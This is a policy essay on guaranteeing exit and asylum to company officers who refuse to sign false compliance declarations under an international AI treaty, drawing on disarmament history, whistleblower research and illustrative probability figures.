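The Cuban programme is the best historical test because it covered medical staff but not the teachers and engineers whom Cuba also sent abroad. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in every 1,000 medical staff and 4 in every 1,000 teachers deserted each year before the programme began in 2006, and that 20 and 9 did afterwards. Desertion rose by 15 per 1,000 among medical staff and by 5 among teachers, so the programme's own effect would be about 10 per 1,000. If the programme caused that difference, the gap between the two groups should have narrowed after it ended in January 2017. A researcher would have to count desertions to every country, because some doctors who went to the United States would otherwise have deserted to another country, such as Spain. This would be difficult because Cuba holds most of the records and has little reason to share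 them.

Testing a guarantee on signers themselves would take too long. The cleanest method would be to choose half of the companies by lot and give them the guarantee first. Even if it raised the share of officers who refuse an order to lie from 20% to 50%, a very large effect, a study would need about 39 such orders in each half by the usual statistical standards. At two orders a year, the rate in the earlier example, reaching the total of 78 would take 39 years. The verifier would also have to find out which signatures were lies, and officers in the second half would go without protection during the study.

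The verifier also could not judge a guarantee simply by counting the officers who leave. If nobody uses it for ten years, governments may have stopped giving orders that officers could refuse. There may also have been no cheating, or officers may not have believed the promise or, like Lieutenant No, may never have heard of it. It would be easier to study corrections that companies make to declarations shortly before the deadline, and cases where signers resign or lose their posts, because these should happen more often. If a guarantee gives officers more power to object, corrections should become more common at the companies that have it, although some of the increase might come from more careful bookkeeping.

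Smaller experiments could test parts of the idea before any treaty exists. Researchers could adapt the dice games that economists use to study lying. One participant would see the true result, and another, who controls the first one's pay, would order them to sign a false one. Some of those given the order would be promised a fallback payment if they refused, and the researchers would vary the chance that it arrived. This would show whether people respond to an unreliable promise as the model assumes, though with small sums and no risk to anyone's family. Researchers could also randomly vary the terms of hypothetical exit offers and ask AI managers which they would trust. As with the Russian scientists who said they would consider working abroad, the answers would be about intentions.

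Once the first signers take up their posts, the receiving state can ask them in private whether they know the terms, how likely they think they are to get out of the country, and whether they expect it to keep its promise. It can also send volunteers to its embassies, without warning the staff, to pose as signers who have just refused, and record how many get past the front desk and how long the others have to wait outside.

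## How the compelling state would respond, and whether states would agree to the guarantee

A government that intends to cheat would know about the guarantee long before it ordered anyone to sign. It could use that time to choose its signers carefully, watch them, and hide the violation from them. It could also refuse to join an agreement that included the guarantee. An honest government might refuse too, because a senior AI executive who leaves takes the country's secrets along.

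### How a determined government could defeat the guarantee

Harack and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on insiders. Even if a scheme gave every designated employee a regular chance to speak freely in a safe place, their government would still control what happened to them beforehand. It could hide the violation from everyone in the scheme, give the designated posts to people it trusts, or privately threaten employees or their relatives. Keeping sources anonymous would not remove that threat, because employees might believe that their government's spies would learn who had talked, or that the government would punish the whole group if anyone did.

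A verifier could not rule any of this out, even if the government were innocent. Harack and colleagues point out that proving something exists is usually easy, but proving it does not is very hard. A government can show inspectors its vetting rules and personnel files, but it cannot prove that no official has ever spoken privately with an employee. To check, the verifier would have to follow the employees' daily lives, and governments might treat even the home address of someone in an important post as a security matter. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer to monitor AI hardware, because counting advanced chips is far easier than listing everyone who knows a particular fact.

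An exit guarantee offers some protection against threats to a spouse or child who can travel with the officer, but none against collective punishment. An officer who escapes may leave four fellow signers behind to be punished, and the officers most likely to refuse are also the most likely to worry about that.

Concealment is a bigger problem, because a government that hides the violation from its signers doesn't have to order anyone to lie. It could run the forbidden training in a military laboratory while company officers sign declarations that are accurate as far as they know. As a partial remedy, Harack and colleagues suggest digital controls that show with high certainty that particular staff saw particular information at a particular time. If an agreement required this for every signer, a company could not easily keep its officers ignorant. The controls would not reveal a separate military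 project, which the verifier could find only by noticing that chips were missing. The guarantee can therefore deter cheating only inside the companies whose officers sign.

### Whether a small, loyal group could carry out a large violation

Baker and colleagues answer that a large violation needs many people. Major AI projects typically involve hundreds of staff, and a hidden data centre would add builders, suppliers and administrators. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting the violation, the chance that at least one of 300 people reports it is about 95%. With 20 people it is 18%, and if the government has picked 20 who each have only a 0.1% chance of reporting, it is 2%. The chance of a report therefore depends more on how many people know, and how loyal they are, than on how willing the average employee is to report.

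Evading technical checks would also create new witnesses. A state would need specialists to defeat monitoring features built into chips, whether by finding weaknesses in the hardware, tampering with the chips or slipping an altered design into production. Someone with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing a design normally leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval. An academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, and said the few groups best at breaking into hardware know one another. A verifier might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to talk.

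This is a good argument for personnel checks, but it supports an exit guarantee more strongly for specialists than for signers. The government can choose signers for their loyalty, but it has to choose specialists from the few people with the right skills.

Baker and colleagues accept that automation could shrink the staff and weaken all these checks. They suggest an agreement might require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could have that training removed, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered a related idea, AI models that refuse to help anyone violate a treaty. They thought this was probably feasible within a few years for the models of the time, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

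Scher and Thiergart are also more hopeful about getting information from people, writing that whistleblower programmes and interviews "are likely to be effective". Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective such programmes are, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. These researchers largely share the doubts of Harack and colleagues about loyalty.

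Much of the disagreement is about how well a measure must work. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, and conclude that whistleblower schemes would not work if an agreement covered the secret projects of armies and intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart also expect powerful states to try to cheat, but they want measures that committed governments could combine and start using soon, even if each has gaps. A guarantee that exposed one violation in three would fail Harack and colleagues' standard but meet Scher and Thiergart's. The latter seems fairer here, since none of these writers proposes relying on signatures alone.

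It remains unclear whether a few dozen loyal people could carry out a violation large enough to matter. This becomes more likely as AI systems do more of the work.

### What a refusal or a vacancy tells the verifier

A verifier might see an officer refuse and produce evidence, refuse without explanation, or disappear from the post before the deadline. Suppose the verifier watches one officer. As in the first example, it starts with a 10% suspicion that the state is cheating, and the officer has a 20% chance of refusing to sign a lie. A quarter of officers who refuse bring evidence that the verifier can check. All these figures are invented.

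| What the verifier sees | Chance if the state is cheating | Chance if it is honest | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with evidence | 5% | 0.05% | 92% |
| Silent refusal | 15% | 1% | 63% |
| Unexplained vacancy | 20% | 10% | 18% |

With evidence, the verifier also knows where to look. A silent refusal justifies an inspection but doesn't show what to inspect. A vacancy barely raises suspicion, because executives leave their jobs for many reasons.

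Several silent refusals can be as informative as a documented one. If two officers at the same company refuse independently, the verifier's suspicion rises to about 96%. The refusals might not be independent, since two honest officers could both refuse because the same accounts confused them. Still, this is a reason to protect officers who refuse and say nothing, because together they can give the verifier strong evidence without revealing any secrets.

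Before the deadline, a cheating government would try to dismiss any officer who might refuse to sign. If it always succeeded, the verifier would never see a refusal. It would see a vacancy 40% of the time under a cheating government and 10% of the time under an honest one, so a vacancy would raise its estimate of the probability of cheating only to 31%. Suppose also that every company had to explain any vacancy and let the verifier interview the person who left. Honest companies could nearly always comply, so perhaps only 1% of their posts would be vacant without explanation. Even if the cheating government invented a convincing explanation half the time, an unexplained vacancy would raise the estimate to 69%.

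Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can make the refusal a breach. The same rule could apply to a state that won't produce a former signer. The rule should apply to the state's conduct, not the officer's silence, because the Iraqi scientists who declined private interviews mostly had no weapons to reveal.

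Watching where experts go is an old idea. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) proposed that scientists' organisations keep a register of people with weapons skills and note when they changed jobs or stopped publishing. Joseph Rotblat's own departure from the Manhattan Project, where he worked as a physicist on the first atomic bomb, shows how little a silent exit can reveal. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He later recalled that American security officers had a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. He said he agreed to tell colleagues only that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which gave them no reason to ask whether they should leave too.

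### Who is left to sign

An officer who refuses and leaves gives the verifier useful information once, and the replacement will probably be someone the government trusts more. If the government replaced all five officers in the first example with people who each had a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would sign a lie would rise from about 33% to 90%. Five signatures would then lower the verifier's suspicion from 10% to about 9%, instead of to 3.5% as before.

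This loss may be acceptable if the first refusal leads to an inspection that finds the violation. It is much harder to justify if the verifier does nothing, because the company will have lost its most scrupulous officer and the government will have learned that it faces no consequences. A verifier should therefore decide before the first deadline how it will respond to a silent refusal.

The guarantee could also change who becomes a signer. Even a government with no plan to cheat might choose loyal executives to avoid losing one to a foreign country. Suppose the guarantee would raise the chance that an ordinary executive refuses to sign a false statement from 5% to 15%, but the government responds by appointing people whose chance is 4% even with the guarantee. The verifier would then be worse off than without the guarantee.

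Drafters could make it harder for the government to replace signers with loyalists by attaching the duty to sign to particular posts and fixing a minimum term. They could also let the verifier draw five signers by lot, shortly before each deadline, from perhaps thirty senior staff at each company. The government would then have to find thirty loyal people who could also run an AI developer. Assuming families of four, the receiving state would have to prepare visas for 120 people per company instead of 20, and all of them would need to know the terms of the guarantee.

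### Why even an honest government might object

Harack and colleagues warn that a whistleblower who physically defects could reveal "every key secret known by that person". They describe a general conflict between transparency and security, in which the openness that proves compliance also exposes information a rival could exploit. How severe the conflict is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information comes with it, and how much the rival's spies already know.

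An exit guarantee does badly at limiting disclosure to what is relevant to the agreement. A power meter can report a single number, but an executive who leaves also takes knowledge that has nothing to do with the agreement. The best witnesses may also be the people a government least wants to lose. A head of infrastructure can say whether chips are missing because he or she knows where the rest are, and those locations are military secrets if the armed forces depend on the chips.

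Even a government that never gave an improper order would risk losing executives under the guarantee. If 1% of its fifty signers refused each year for personal reasons, and all of them left, it would lose a senior executive about every two years. It would also have given foreign intelligence agencies a list of the signers' names. A rival that offered those people a home and a salary would appear to be recruiting them, however the offer was described in the agreement.

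China and the United States would both have to make exceptions to their secrecy laws. Under Chinese law, an executive who told a foreign inspector about a hidden state project could face espionage charges. The American government could classify such a project and prosecute an officer who described it. An American officer would have more ways to resist at home. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has held that officials generally cannot force people to profess what they do not believe. The officer could ask a court to block the order, but courts sometimes dismiss cases that would expose state secrets, and the officer might have only days to find a lawyer with the right clearance.

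Since the War of Independence, American law has protected some people who report official misconduct. HKS Student Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* recounts that two naval officers, Samuel Shaw and Richard Marven, saw their commander, Esek Hopkins, torturing British prisoners in 1777. The navy dismissed them for reporting it, and they faced libel suits. The Continental Congress took their side and made reporting misconduct a duty. But the two officers had complained to their own country's legislature. Telling a foreign body is a much bigger step, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty protecting people who do so.

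Governments also have reasons to accept the guarantee. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* notes that a country that cheats could benefit from its rivals' restraint without restraining itself, so a government that intends to comply has reason to protect people who might expose cheating. Such a government may also want the other side to believe its officers' signatures, which is easier if the officers could have refused to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they prefer that risk to a race to build superintelligence. A government that sees less danger in such a race would probably decide differently.

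Officers could still defect without an asylum clause, because the United States can already admit foreign insiders under the CIA Act and other governments can make private offers. An agreement could replace some of those offers with public rules on where officers go and what anyone may ask them. Baker and colleagues think states may see a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate in a way that espionage is not.

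### What disarmament drafts have offered

Lawyers and scientists have proposed clauses like this for more than sixty years. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, included one in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for disarming every country under a stronger United Nations. In the 1960 edition, as Rotblat quotes it, anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to a UN inspection service. No nation could penalise informants. The General Assembly would later make rules on rewards for them and "the provision of asylum to them and their families".

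Other writers of the time tried to make reporting more likely. In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free award of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved wrong. Lewis Bohn, an American arms-control analyst, wanted each government to publicise its citizens' duty to report, and to treat failure to publicise it as a major violation. An agreement could easily copy Bohn's idea by requiring governments to give every signer the terms of the exit guarantee in writing, and the verifier could check that they had.

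Rotblat also reports a 1958 poll in six democracies, in which at least half of those interviewed said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. The figure was 84% among scientists and engineers and 69% among everyone else. Scientists made up only about 1.5% of the sample, and they risked nothing by saying yes to a pollster.

He accepted the common view that citizens' reporting would work poorly in dictatorships, but thought a treaty could help. A country like Iraq would have to either join and accept monitoring offices where people could report, or stay out and face sanctions. He believed a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. Iraq's later history gives this limited support. The government had to correct its declarations after Hussein Kamel fled, but Mahdi Obeidi kept his buried centrifuge parts secret until Saddam Hussein had fallen.

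The most detailed clause is in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which lawyers, scientists and disarmament campaigners drafted and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted to the United Nations in 2007. Its Article VII makes reporting a duty that overrides national security laws and employment contracts. Anyone who reports a violation has a "right of asylum in all other States Parties" if they are in danger where they live. An international agency could also pay for important information, though that provision is in brackets, which mark it as unsettled.

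Several of the convention's details would suit AI officers. The asylum right depends on danger in the country where a person lives, even temporarily, rather than in their country of citizenship, so it would cover an Indian citizen at an American developer, whom ordinary refugee law might not cover. Someone who confesses to a violation before the agency learns of it from another source may escape punishment, which would help an officer who had already signed false statements. The convention also calls for governments to plan suitable jobs, including work as inspectors, for people whose weapons facilities close, but it doesn't guarantee such jobs to people who flee.

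It treats refusal inconsistently. An employer may not discriminate against someone who has "opposed any practice as a suspected violation", which could include an officer who declines to sign, but only a person who reports has a right of asylum. An officer who refused without reporting would have job protection in the country that gave the order but no right to enter any other.

No disarmament treaty in force contains such a right. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, explains that the early proposals lost support first because of American fears of spying and then because aircraft and satellites let governments monitor weapons without relying on citizens. Negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted in 2017, considered a "Rotblat clause" to protect people who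 report violations but did not agree to it. No nuclear-armed state took part in those talks. Since governments without nuclear weapons did not agree to the clause, the leading AI powers are unlikely to agree readily to a similar guarantee.

Chip monitoring could now displace personnel schemes, as satellites once did. Other governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it, which is a reason to keep personnel schemes alongside chip monitoring.

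### Terms that might make the clause acceptable

Sending officers to a third country would make the guarantee look less like recruitment. This would matter most for American officers, because one who fled to China would look like a traitor to most of the public, and few people would believe anything the officer said afterwards.

A neutral host would need to withstand pressure from a great power. While Ecuador was considering Edward Snowden's request in June 2013, American politicians threatened its trade preferences. Ecuador renounced the preferences itself but never took him in. China went further in a dispute that wasn't about asylum. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at America's request in December 2018. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, whom it released in September 2021 as Meng flew home. Several countries could share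 the risk by making the promise together and agreeing to respond jointly if the compelling state retaliated against one of them.

An agreement could also limit what an officer may disclose. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance what kinds of information a whistleblower may give and what questions a verifier may ask. People could hand over models, data or code only through technology that keeps them confidential. The home state could then ask its employees whether the verifier had pressed them for more.

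That last check fails for an officer who never goes home. The receiving state would have to prove that its intelligence service had not questioned the officer outside the official interviews, and it could not, just as the home state could not prove that it had made no threats. Sealed recordings of the official interviews, which an arbitrator could open in a dispute, would show only what the verifier had asked. A non-aligned host with no frontier AI companies would at least have less use for the secrets.

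Reciprocity might reassure governments that the clause was not aimed at them. Each power would promise the same treatment to the other's officers, and each could pay in advance into the fund that would support its own officers. This would be a milder version of Szilard's award. An officer would depend on money that the accused government had already given up, so the charge of foreign bribery would be less convincing.

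Even on equal terms, more officers might leave some countries than others. Chinese officials might expect more Chinese executives to want to live in the West than Western executives to want to live in China. Americans might worry that Chinese citizens at American developers would use the clause to take their knowledge home. The Princeton report describes a similar imbalance among independent analysts of nuclear programmes, who are mostly in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study the countries that worry Western leaders. If only Chinese officers used the guarantee, it would soon look like part of the same pattern. The verifier should therefore publish how it treats refusals in every member state, and inspect American companies as readily as Chinese ones.

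If negotiators still reject the clause, other countries can offer admission without it. The UN General Assembly declared in 1967 that granting asylum is a peaceful and humanitarian act that no state should regard as unfriendly, but the declaration isn't binding, and governments do take offence. President Barack Obama cancelled a meeting with Vladimir Putin in August 2013 partly because Russia had let Snowden stay. A country can still issue a visa or fund a salary without the compelling state's consent. Signers need that consent to travel with their families, and the verifier needs it to interview people who have lost their posts, so negotiators with limited influence should try to secure those two terms first.
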